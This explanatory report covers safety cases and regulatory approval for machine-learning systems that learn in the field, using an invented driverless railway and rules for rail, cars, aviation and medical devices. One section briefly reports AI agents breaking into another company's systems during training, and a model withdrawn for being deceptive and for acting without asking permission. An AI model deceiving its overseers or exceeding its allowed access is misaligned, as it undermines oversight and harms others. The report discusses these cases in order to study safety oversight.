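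Within the context, the developer has to identify the hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, which specifies how the system must operate to mitigate them. They then have to show that the design satisfies this concept at each level, from the whole train down to its subsystems. Some items also need their own argument. For instance, a list of hazardous scenarios is useful only if there are good reasons to think it is complete.

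The guidance's eight stages cover the operating context, hazardous scenarios, safe operating concept, safety requirements, design, hazardous failures, operation outside the context, and verification. A railway could go through them twice, first for the learning phase and then for the release. In the learning case, the context would be a closed line and the operating concept would include the attendant and the speed limit. In the release case, both would describe the public service. Fine-tuning the detector then leaves most of the first four stages intact, but engineers have to repeat the verification and the search for hazardous failures. If the train depends on the network to recognise that it has left its context, they also have to recheck that function.

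SACE covers only work done before deployment, and Hawkins and colleagues assume that someone has already defined "sufficiently safe". A train that learns on its future line is in practice already operating, so the safety case for the learning phase should be complete before the first run.

SACE leaves machine-learning components to a companion method called AMLAS. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) lists its six stages as scoping, safety requirements, data management, model training, model verification and deployment. AMLAS connects the hazards of the whole system to requirements on the model. On the invented railway, a train at 80 km/h needs 247 metres to stop, and about 22 more if the equipment takes a second to respond. The detector might then have to report a person at least 269 metres ahead in all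 but one of 500 encounters. Fine-tuning does not change this requirement, but the developer has to repeat the last four stages.

AMLAS can produce very long arguments. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) cites a study that applied it to pedestrian detection in cars, and reports that the argument was huge even with a very restricted ODD and that it was unclear whether the argument was complete.

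### The safe.trAIn project

Zeller and Schnitzer of Siemens took part in safe.trAIn, a German project that wrote an example safety case for an obstacle detector on a driverless regional train. The project wanted the detector to be as good overall as a human driver. It translated this into a failure rate of about 1% on demand, meaning that the detector may miss about one obstacle in 100, measured on recorded scenarios with known answers.

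This target is much easier to test than a rate per kilometre. By the 3/n formula, 300 independent encounters without a miss would support it. But it is less demanding than the invented railway's target, because with one encounter every 2,000 km, a 1% miss rate means five dangerous misses per million km. The comparison with drivers is also a problem. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often compare AI systems with people or machines that nobody formally certified, which weakens the argument.

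According to Zeller's keynote *Safety Assurance of a Driverless Regional Train* (2025), the safety case rests on five "pillars": development processes, redundant detectors, an understanding of why the system gives its answers, testing, and monitoring in operation. To understand the network's answers, the project measured which visual concepts it used. The concepts "vehicle on rail" and "human on rail" scored identically in one layer, which the project took as a sign that the network was responding to a shared context. This matters for fine-tuning on site because nearly every picture of an obstacle there has the same track behind it.

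To organise the evidence, the project listed 22 "AI safety concerns", which are properties of machine learning that could make the train less safe. Engineers break each concern into specific goals, set a requirement they can check, and gather evidence at the stage of development where the concern arises. To address the concern "lack of robustness", for example, a regional train needs tests in fog and heavy rain, whereas a vehicle inside a factory generally doesn't. Setting the thresholds is the hardest step. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it is often unclear how a given score affects the safety of the whole train, so experts have to judge.

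They identify suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. Some of these produce test results, while others consist of reviews and documentation. The project could not show that it had dealt with four:

- **Synthetic data.** Nobody has convincingly shown that the gap between generated and real images is harmless.
- **Corner cases.** Engineers need a way to find the rare cases within the ODD, and a monitor that reliably detects situations missing from the training data.
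- **Uncertainty.** The project did not address how to show that it had sufficiently reduced the different kinds of uncertainty.
- **Data drift.** Methods exist for noticing that conditions have changed, but the project had not applied them to its train.

The project set aside the last concern, concept drift, because it assumed that obstacles will not change significantly (people, for example, will not evolve within a train's lifetime).

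All four open concerns would affect the invented railway if it opened in October after a summer of trials. It would have no recordings of snow, so generated snow scenes would be the obvious substitute. The first real snow would then test both the detector and the monitor.

Other gaps lie outside any list of model properties. In *Mind the Gaps* (2020), Simon Burton, Ibrahim Habli and colleagues describe a semantic gap between what people intend a system to do and what its specification says. The German railway rule that the project quotes requires a driver to prevent harm from the train, but the safe.trAIn specification covers only people on the track and heavy obstacles that could injure passengers. A driver who sees children playing beside the track might slow down, whereas a detector could meet its specification without reporting them, and the train would carry on at full speed. More test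 data cannot close this gap, because the fault lies in the definition of a correct answer.

Burton's team also describes a responsibility gap, in which no one had enough control or knowledge to be fairly blamed, and a liability gap, in which victims have no ordinary route to compensation. Fine-tuning on site could widen both gaps, because the supplier's engineers, the operator's annotators and the assessor each contribute to the final version.

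### From retraining to approval

The safety case for the release covers a single version of the system, so the developer also needs a procedure for replacing that version. Zeller and colleagues at Siemens call theirs "safe MLOps", after a software practice that joins development and operation in a continuous loop. They give three reasons to retrain: staff find an anomaly in operation, the operating environment changes, or new legislation adds a mandatory test.

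Engineers first test the new model alone, then with the other software in simulation, and then on the target computer with real sensors. Field tests follow, first in shadow mode and then in an "operative mode", in which the new software also controls the train. If the model fails its requirements, the team can return to any earlier stage, including the choice of data. An independent assessor then reviews the safety case, and the train enters service only if the assessment succeeds.

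In this order, the new model controls the train during the operative field test before the assessor has approved the model, so the learning case can cover that test. Zeller and colleagues describe running these tests on test tracks. If a developer runs them on the future line, someone independent should approve the learning case before they start.

Assessment also takes time, which is why railways have traditionally updated safety software at intervals of months or years. Suppose assessment takes 90 days on the invented railway. To open on day 180, the assessor would have to start on day 90 with version 4, and versions 5 and 6 would come too late. If the developer stopped updating on day 90, version 4 would cover 360,000 km before opening. If it had no misses over that distance, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 8.3 per million km, compared with 25 for version 6 under the original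 plan.

Faster assessment would require reusing earlier results, which Zeller and colleagues list among their unsolved problems. They also need a way to adapt the safety case automatically when the data or the ODD changes. Lee and colleagues write that a system's owner may not control its updates, because many AI applications depend on another company's model, which can change without notice. A railway that buys its detector should therefore insist on a contract that forbids the supplier from changing the approved version.

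### Proving less about the learned part

The release case would be easier to write if safety depended less on the neural network. In *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026), the French company CLEARSY describes a study it carried out for the International Union of Railways that pairs a model with an independent safety controller. The model examines an image and proposes, for example, that the track is clear. The controller checks that proposal against rules about the gauge, curvature and parallelism of the rails. CLEARSY concludes that safety relies solely on the controller, so nobody has to justify the model's inner workings. The page cites a proof of concept with the image network U-Net but gives no error rates.

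The controller can catch mistakes that break a rule. If the model marks a fence as a rail, the distance between the two "rails" will probably be wrong and the controller can reject the result. But if the model misses a person standing between the rails, the rails it marks are still parallel and the right distance apart, so the controller would accept the result. The developer could require an unbroken view of both rails over the whole stopping distance, which would catch some obstacles because they hide part of a rail. However, the model might fill in the hidden part because it has learned that rails are continuous. Unless the controller has its own view of the track, safety still depends partly on the model.

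A second sensor provides such a view. The safe.trAIn design includes AI-based detectors and a lidar-based detector that does not use AI. On the invented railway, the target is for the whole system to miss no more than 0.2% of encounters. If the camera misses 5% and the lidar 4%, and their failures are independent, together they miss 0.2%, which just meets the target. The developer then needs only 60 clean encounters to support the camera's figure and 75 to support the lidar's, instead of 1,500 for a camera working alone.

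The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the camera and lidar fail independently. If the camera misses a quarter of the people whom the lidar misses, perhaps because fog affects both, the combined miss rate is 1%, five times the target. Updating the camera's model doesn't change the lidar's own record, but engineers have to measure again how often both sensors miss the same person.

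The developer can also limit what the detector can do. Certified train protection, such as the European Train Control System, enforces speed limits and keeps trains apart. An advisory detector working under it could send a brake request but never release the brakes or raise the speed. A bad update could then cause needless stops, which can injure standing passengers, but it could not make the train pass a red signal.

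How much this helps depends on what else protects against obstacles. If a driver is on board, or fences and platform doors keep people off the track, a missed detection leaves the railway about as safe as it was without the detector. On an open line with no driver, the protection system cannot detect a person between the rails, so the detector is the main safeguard and needs a full release case, even if it is labelled advisory.

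### Licences that widen in stages

A developer can also seek approval for limited use first. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research organisation, proposes this for military systems that learn. Each licence would cover stated missions in stated conditions, much as a driving licence allows certain vehicles on certain roads. A driving licence is not meant as proof beyond all doubt that the driver is safe.

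Their example is a reconnaissance drone that struggles in strong wind. It might first be licensed for light winds over flat ground, then separately for stronger winds and for ground with obstacles, and only later for both at once. Separate licences matter because two manageable difficulties can be dangerous together. Similarly, a detector that has worked well in fog by day and in clear weather at night has not yet been shown to work in fog at night.

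The invented railway could use four licences. The first would allow trains to run at 40 km/h on a closed line with an attendant, and the second would allow 80 km/h under the same supervision. The learning case would support both. The third would let two trains carry passengers in summer conditions with a frozen model and an attendant on board. The fourth would remove the attendant. Evidence from each stage supports the next only where it is relevant. For example, 1,000 successful stops at 40 km/h don't show that the detector's range is long enough at 80 km/h.

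Tate and colleagues propose testing the system again after further learning and issuing a new licence, which might be narrower. If it is, the operator may be able to restore the version it originally fielded. On a train, this works only if engineers have kept the thresholds, monitor settings and calibration that went with that version, because the old model has not been tested with the new settings.

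Developers may underestimate the work this approach involves. A design change can invalidate the arguments behind existing licences, so the team has to earn those licences again. Tate's group also concluded in 2016 that test methods were not yet good enough to support fielding autonomous systems that learn.

### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies have started writing something similar to a learning case for language-model agents. Safety cases usually concern deployment, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) includes deployment in its definition of a safety case. OpenAI began applying the idea to training after its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026.

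In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, but not later use of the model inside or outside the company.

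According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers review each case and any of them can veto the run. The managers in charge of training are also assessed on safety in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

OpenAI already had stopping rules in August. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. Monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered. The company also held back its largest planned run while it gathered evidence from smaller ones, much as a railway might first run its trains at 40 km/h.

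OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches customers. During research, the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it cannot yet fully trust the model's alignment. It now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. A learning case that gives the detector no credit rests on similar reasoning. Later, when the model has wider access, the safety argument has to depend more on the model's own behaviour.

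A model can complete its training and still fail the release review. According to the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI said it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking for permission. He is unsure whether the training guidelines would be enough, but thinks they would greatly improve on current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

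The main weakness compared with the Siemens process is that the managers with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI's internal safety group may also review the company's decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, but neither is an outside assessor.

OpenAI wants to be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that it can undo the effects. This guideline would be useful on a railway too. Suppose version 3 of the detector proposed labels for new recordings, and engineers later discover that it overlooks people who are sitting down. They would have to find every image it labelled, correct the labels and retest any later version trained on them.

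## What regulators require for field learning and for later changes

Public authorities set rules for testing, releasing and later changing trains, cars, aircraft and medical devices, so developers do not decide alone whether their safety case is good enough. The rules differ on who may run an unproven system in public, whether the model has to be frozen at release, and which later changes need a new approval. Most of the rules were written with conventional products in mind, so a developer who fine-tunes on site has to work out how rules about "tests" and "changes" apply to new weights.

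### Main-line railways in Europe

Regulation 402/2013 sets a common safety method for changes to main-line railways in the European Union. The company proposing a change first decides whether the change affects safety. If it does, the company's experts use the six criteria in the table to judge whether the change is significant. The last column applies these criteria to the invented railway's monthly detector updates.

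| Criterion | What the experts consider | A monthly update of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Failure consequence | The credible worst case, given any safeguards outside the system | A train hits a person, unless a fence or second sensor prevents it |
| Novelty | Whether the change is new to the sector or to the company | High for the first version, lower for later ones |
| Complexity | How complicated the change is | The procedure is routine, but every weight may change |
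| Monitoring | Whether the company can watch the change in use and step in | Difficult, because nobody may notice a miss |
| Reversibility | Whether the company can go back to the earlier system | Easy, if engineers kept the old weights and settings |
| Additionality | Recent safety-related changes that the company judged not significant | Earlier updates count together with this one |

The regulation gives no scores or thresholds. The company has to document its reasoning but decides for itself whether a change is significant, so a railway could treat each monthly update as minor. The additionality criterion guards against this by requiring the company to consider recent minor changes together. If each of five updates raised the miss rate by 10%, too little to notice in any one test, the system would miss 61% more people after all five than before them.

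For a significant change, the company must identify the hazards, show that the risks are acceptable and have an independent assessment body review the work. It can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, comparing the system with a similar one, or estimating the risk explicitly. The comparison is hard to make for a fine-tuned detector, because the similar system must have been proven in use under similar conditions, and a previous version that drove for 30 days would hardly qualify.

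An explicit risk estimate is no easier. Under a 2015 amendment, a company need not reduce a risk further if the technical failure behind it could directly kill only a few people and happens at most once in 10 million operating hours. With trains that cover 400 km in a 20-hour day, the invented railway's target allows one dangerous miss per 50,000 hours, 200 times the rate in the amendment. The railway would need to justify its target another way, such as by comparison with human drivers, as the safe.trAIn project did.

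A train also needs its own authorisation before it enters service. National rules determine whether test runs before then need a temporary authorisation from the safety authority. Under Directive 2016/797, the EU's rail interoperability law, a modified train needs a new authorisation if, among other cases, the work might reduce its overall level of safety. A developer who fine-tunes a detector would have difficulty ruling out such a reduction, because the tests would rarely be large enough.

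Both laws exclude metros and trams, which follow national rules. The detector on a driverless metro in Europe could therefore be fine-tuned without the EU's test for significant changes, unless national law or the operator adopts that test.

### Railway standards and a British toolkit

European rail suppliers usually work to three standards, whichever law applies. EN 50126 describes the life cycle of a railway system, EN 50129 covers safety cases for signalling electronics, and EN 50716, which replaced two older standards in 2023, covers software. When engineers change safety-related software, they return to the appropriate phase of development and repeat the phases that follow. They can do this for a new frozen version every few months, but not for a model that updates itself between stations.

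EN 50129 also lets a supplier write one safety case for a generic product and another for its application on each line. The case for the line can then focus on local matters, such as signal positions. Fine-tuning undermines this division because it changes the product itself. If the supplier changes only the map, it can treat the detector as the approved one with local settings, but it can't do this with a detector trained on line B.

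Britain also uses the common safety method. *Enabling the effective introduction of AI solutions into rail* describes an "AI Change Toolkit" from the Rail Safety and Standards Board (RSSB). A company answers open questions to define its change, then further questions, based on the significance criteria, to assess it. Its answers lead to guidance on the concerns they raise. RSSB calls the toolkit a proof of concept and is still refining the questions and writing the guidance. Completing the toolkit gives a company a better list of problems to solve, but does not amount to approval.

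### American transit

A transit agency certifies its own project before revenue service by working through a list of safety requirements, and a state agency oversees it. The Federal Transit Administration doesn't approve trains or their software. The same arrangement covers pre-revenue running, so there is no separate permit for a system that is still learning.

After revenue service begins, the agency needs a process for identifying changes that could introduce hazards or affect safety performance, and it must assess the risks of any that might. The rules contain no special test for machine learning, so the agency must decide whether new weights are such a change, and it would be hard to argue that they aren't. If the agency buys its detector, it also depends on the supplier to report the update.

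### California's permits for robotaxis

Two state agencies regulate robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (use by the public outside a test programme). The Public Utilities Commission regulates passenger service.

Before testing on public roads, the developer must test the vehicle under controlled conditions that resemble the intended ODD and judge it safe to operate in that ODD. To test without a driver, the developer also needs a communication link to a remote operator and a plan for how police and firefighters should deal with the car. The DMV doesn't require the developer to freeze the software during road testing, with or without a driver.

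A developer that holds only testing permits may not charge for rides, but the Public Utilities Commission's pilot permits allow it to carry members of the public for free. To collect fares, it needs deployment permits from both agencies. By the Federal Transit Administration's definition, however, a free robotaxi pilot open to everyone would already be in revenue service while the car was still officially under test.

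The DMV's deployment permit applies to a stated ODD. A developer needs approval before it adds a new area or type of road, and in November 2025 the DMV approved much of the Bay Area and Southern California for Waymo. A software update that stays within the approved conditions generally needs no new permit. In fact, the state requires the developer to keep the car's maps and software current as streets and traffic laws change.

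A developer needs approval to send an unchanged model onto a new type of road, but generally not to retrain the model and keep it on the same roads. Either step can weaken the earlier evidence, so these priorities are slightly wrong for a fine-tuned model. A better rule for software might require the developer to report any retraining of the components that detect people, along with the number of regressions found.

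California relies more on reports and sanctions. Companies that test driverless cars must report collisions within ten days and disengagements once a year. The DMV can also suspend a permit, as it did in October 2023 after a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a collision.

In April 2025 the DMV proposed a broad revision of its rules that would require developers of light vehicles to complete 50,000 test miles before moving to the next stage. By the 3/n formula, 50,000 miles without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about one per 17,000 miles. That is enough testing to expose a poor system, but far too little to measure the rate of fatal crashes. Applicants in late 2026 will need to check which parts of the revision have taken effect.

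In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles at federal level, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can demand crash reports and recalls afterwards. The EU and other places that apply UN Regulation 156 control updates more directly. A manufacturer there must have an approved system for managing software updates and check whether each update affects anything that the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before releasing the update.

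### Learned and learning AI in American aviation

Aviation regulators have dealt with learning more explicitly. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* separates learned AI from learning AI. Engineers train learned AI and assess that version before anyone relies on it, and it stays static in the operating environment. Learning AI continues to change in operation, so nobody can assess every version, and the safety argument has to cover the learning process itself.

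The distinction between learned AI and learning AI depends on when the model changes, not on how it was trained. A model that learned by reinforcement in a simulator and was then frozen is learned AI. An obstacle detector that adjusted its weights between stations would be learning AI, even if it used ordinary labelled examples.

The FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for learned AI, because they set performance requirements without prescribing the design. Its software guidance is not adequate, because engineers cannot trace a neural network's weights back to written requirements. The aircraft's designer may record data in service, train the model further and release an updated version, but each new version has to go through safety assurance. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often a designer can update. If assurance took 90 days, as assessment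 did on the invented railway, and versions went through it one at a time, the designer could release about four a year.

In the initial assurance, the designer must also consider all the conditions the product will encounter in its lifetime. For a railway, these would include winter, even if the trials took place in summer.

The FAA still treats the assurance of learning AI as a research topic. It is concerned that a system may learn something inaccurate, or something true only of a few cases, and become less safe than the version it started from. It suggests that such systems may need new regulations, with active performance monitoring or repeated certification.

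Companies can gain early experience on experimental aircraft and small drones, for which the FAA accepts a lower level of safety than for scheduled flights. An aircraft with an experimental certificate may not carry people or goods for payment, so, as in California, the developer can learn in the real environment but can't earn fares from the unproven system.

*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes an early project with the FAA. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft-electronics company where Cofer works, replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude. The company deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. The function has design assurance level D, the second lowest of five, and the pilot can ignore the advice. Collins documented the network's design and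 ODD, its training data and procedure, and the test results. The FAA then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing regulations.

The agreement is a useful precedent for documentation but a weak one for driverless trains. A pilot can reject a poor altitude recommendation from the network, but nobody would be on board the invented railway's trains to intervene if the system failed to detect a person. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA's first approvals will also focus on models that stay fixed after deployment.

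### The European aviation agency's proposals

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance rather than individual projects. In March 2024, it published Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning. EASA does not present the paper as definitive, but companies can use it to prepare applications until formal rules exist.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept only offline supervised learning, and will not accept machine learning in items at the two most demanding assurance levels. EASA wants training kept separate from the model that runs on the aircraft, which stays fixed once installed. Engineers must be able to trace that model to a known dataset and training run, and must test it on independent data that reflect operating conditions. If they later change the onboard computer or the development environment, they must analyse which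 assurance work to repeat, because the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

These requirements fit a detector that its developer fine-tunes away from the vehicle and then freezes.

EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), the public had three months to comment, and EASA envisages controlled experimentation in lower-risk areas. The proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning for later, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular fields. Its terms of reference for this work list the regulations it intends to amend, including those on aircrew,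 air traffic management and aerodromes.

Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which EASA released on 3 June 2026, is the first version to cover reinforcement learning. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August. The draft also covers "Level 3" applications, in which the human user may be remote or absent, so they are closer to a driverless train than pilot-advisory systems are. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described Issue 03 and NPA 2025-07 as proposals.

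By including reinforcement learning, EASA widens the range of training methods it is prepared to discuss. This alone doesn't allow an aircraft to keep learning in flight. European rules provide a "permit to fly" for test flights before certification, with its own conditions and limits.

### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that would suit periodic fine-tuning. A company that wants to try an unproven, potentially harmful device on patients must first get approval for the study from the FDA and an ethics board, and informed consent from the patients. The patients therefore know about the experiment and can refuse to take part, unlike the pedestrians around a test car. The company may charge only enough to recover its costs.

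When a manufacturer asks the FDA for permission to sell a medical device, it submits evidence about a particular version. Since December 2022, American law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with that version. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA published final guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

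A plan starts by describing the specific modifications the manufacturer intends to make. The description must state whether every device will receive the same update or whether versions will differ between sites, as they would if a hospital's own data were used for fine-tuning. A modification protocol then explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update, and sets the criteria the update must meet. Finally, an impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the modifications, both individually and in combination.

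In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA illustrated the idea with software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer planned to retrain it to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies. If a new version passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it. But if the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer can't advertise that ability under the original plan, because it is a new claim about what the device does.

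A plan for the invented railway's detector could allow the developer to retrain the weights on recordings from the line, but not to change the cameras, the object classes or the ODD. Before each release, an independent assessor would test the new version on the 1,500 fresh encounters that the target requires, and a version that missed even one could not be released. Staging 1,500 encounters takes about a month, so monthly updates would occupy the engineers almost every night.

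The assessor should compare every update with the version that the authority originally approved, because small losses can add up. Suppose the plan allowed each update to lower the detection rate by up to half a percentage point from the previous version. A detector that initially detected 99% of people could pass five tests in a row and end at 96.5%, missing three and a half times as many people as at the start. The additionality criterion in European rail law is also meant to catch small changes that add up.

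### What the EU's AI Act adds

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, which is the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A change does not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the documents for the initial assessment. Otherwise, it counts if it affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

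The Act thus permits learning in service, but the provider has to foresee how it may affect the system's performance. A useful plan would set limits on each kind of error and state what happens when an update exceeds them. A plan that said only "the weights may change" would be too vague, since it would cover both better performance in fog and a failure to detect people in reflective vests.

Article 15(4) also requires reducing feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A detector that proposed labels for its own training images could create such a loop, because any people it overlooked might also be missing from the labels used to train the next version.

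The amended AI Act still exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. For stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, Article 60 of the original Act required a test plan approved by the authorities, a six-month limit with one possible extension, and generally the informed consent of participants.

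### Trains, cars and aircraft under the AI Act

Most of these duties do not apply directly to main-line trains, cars or aircraft, because the laws on those products are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply in full to high-risk systems in these products. The articles on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test programmes) apply in a limited way. The excluded articles include Article 43(4) on planned changes and Article 15(4) on feedback loops.

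The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems can affect these products indirectly. Several of the listed articles amend the laws on rail, road vehicles and aviation so that the European Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under these laws. EASA describes NPA 2025-07 as a response to the requirements. Metros may not be affected even indirectly, because the rail directive in Section B does not cover them.

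The amendment also added the European Union's *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow developers to test Section B products in real conditions outside a sandbox, to check whether they meet the Act's requirements. A country that does so must adopt a framework for the tests. The tests must also comply with the ordinary laws on trains, cars or aircraft, although *Article 60a* prevents those laws from blocking a test where this is necessary for the test to take place.

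The article states that the purpose of such a test is to check the system, and it does not mention training. A developer who wants to fine-tune on the recordings should therefore confirm that the national framework allows it and set aside part of the data to check the system.

The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Member states have until 2 August 2027 to set up national sandboxes, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The amendment also allows the Commission to limit duties for products in Section A, which include medical devices. The Council of the EU text allows this only where the product's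 own law already protects people equally well.

### The rules compared

The table describes the usual case under each set of rules. The EASA entry reflects the agency's guidance and proposals, and the AI Act entry covers only systems to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly.

| Rules | Who may run an unproven system | Must the model be frozen at release? | Which later change needs new approval? |
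|---|---|---|---|
| EU main-line rail | A railway or supplier, with temporary authorisation where national rules require it | In practice, yes | A significant change needs independent assessment; a possible loss of overall safety needs a new vehicle authorisation |
| US transit | The transit agency, under state oversight | No explicit rule | No federal approval; the agency assesses changes that may affect safety |
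| California robotaxis | A holder of a DMV testing permit, without fares | No | A wider ODD, but generally not a software update within it |
| FAA | A developer with an experimental aircraft, without paying passengers | Yes | Every new version needs safety assurance |
| EASA | A developer with a permit to fly | Yes, under current guidance | Depends on an analysis of the change's impact |
| FDA | A company with an approved study and patients' consent | No, if an approved plan covers the updates | A significant change outside the plan |
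| EU AI Act | A developer that meets the conditions for real-world testing | No, if the provider planned the changes in advance | A substantial modification, once the duties apply in 2027 or 2028 |

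## Systems that keep learning in service

A railway keeps changing after it opens, so the developer will want to continue training the model. Regulators mostly allow this if someone has assessed the change to the model or planned it in advance. The main safety question is how thoroughly anyone checks an updated model before it starts to act around passengers.

### Three ways to change a model in service

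With periodic releases, engineers test each frozen version before they install it. An error spreads only as fast as the developer installs the release, and installation can take days or weeks. The old version stays on file, and engineers can restore it if they also kept its thresholds and monitor settings.

With automatic updates, the developer and the assessor agree in advance what may change and by how much, and software then makes the changes without further approval. Suppose the invented railway lets software move the detector's confidence threshold anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6. Raising the threshold can only add missed people and remove false alarms, so engineers can count the missed people at 0.6 and the false alarms at 0.4, knowing that no setting in between will do worse on the same scenes. Changes to weights are less predictable, since a small change can do more harm than a large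 one, so the limit on them has to be an automatic test that every new version must pass. A mistake within the limits can reach every train overnight, but the software can restore the old setting just as quickly.

In the third arrangement, the weights change on the vehicle while it runs. Only built-in constraints, such as a shield, can stop a bad update from affecting the train's next movement. A bad update affects one train at first, but if the trains pool their learning every night, a dirty lens on one train can affect all ten by morning. If they don't pool it, the railway soon has ten different detectors, each with a record that grows by only 400 km a day. Engineers can restore earlier weights only if the train has saved copies and they know when the damage began. If the lens has been dirty for a week, they need a copy from before that week.

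### One update, from alarm to rollback

The table shows a periodic release on the invented railway, some months after opening. The limits are illustrative, and a real railway should set its own before the update starts, when nobody yet has a reason to relax them.

| Step | What the railway does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Drift detection | Compares each day's detector scores with those at release | If nobody can explain an alarm within a day, trains slow to 40 km/h |
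| Retraining | Trains a successor on new recordings mixed with old ones | A sensor fault caused the alarm, or nobody has checked the labels |
| Regression tests | Runs both versions on 1,500 sealed encounters | The successor misses anyone |
| Shadow mode | Runs the successor on all ten trains for 14 days, without control | It misses a person whom the old version or the lidar detects |
| First train | Lets the successor control one train for 15 days | It misses a person or makes 20 needless stops |
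| Full release | Adds three trains, then the other six a week later | The fleet exceeds the same limits, adjusted for distance |
| Rollback | Restores the old weights, thresholds and monitor settings | The old version fails its checks, so attendants take over |

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives or in the relationship between those data and the right answers. A simple alarm tracks the detector's average confidence. Suppose the daily average was 0.92 at release and varied with a standard deviation of 0.01. An alarm set at 0.89 would take about 44 days on average to respond if the average fell to 0.91. A cumulative sum is quicker because it adds up small shortfalls. If xₜ is the average on day t, the software calculates

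Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + 0.92 − xₜ − 0.005)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ exceeds 0.05. It would detect the same fall in about ten days. Both alarms would go off needlessly about once every two or three years, if the daily averages vary independently and follow a normal distribution.

An alarm should start an investigation, because retraining may be the wrong response. If the cause is a dirty lens, someone should clean it. A model retrained on the blurred pictures might work better until the next cleaning and worse afterwards.

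Releasing a new version to a single train first mainly catches frequent faults. If the old version made one needless stop every 500 km, we would expect 12 in the first train's 6,000 km. A new version that was no worse would reach 20 needless stops about 2% of the time, while one that stopped twice as often would do so about 82% of the time. But a new version with ten dangerous misses per million km, ten times the target, would have a 94% chance of completing the 6,000 km without one. Starting with one train still reduces the harm from rare faults, since the other nine keep the old version for those 15 days.

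Staff should be able to order a rollback before anyone has found the cause of a problem. A rollback restores whatever weakness prompted the update, so the railway may need a lower speed limit until the next update.

### Waymo and school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses began with an update to cars that were already carrying the public. Every American state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. Waymo gave its account of the fault to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

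Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the software sometimes classified a car that was yielding to a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the stop arm was still out. It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo had retrained a model or rewritten code. Either could cause this kind of fault, in which an old rule that worked with the previous component fails with the new one.

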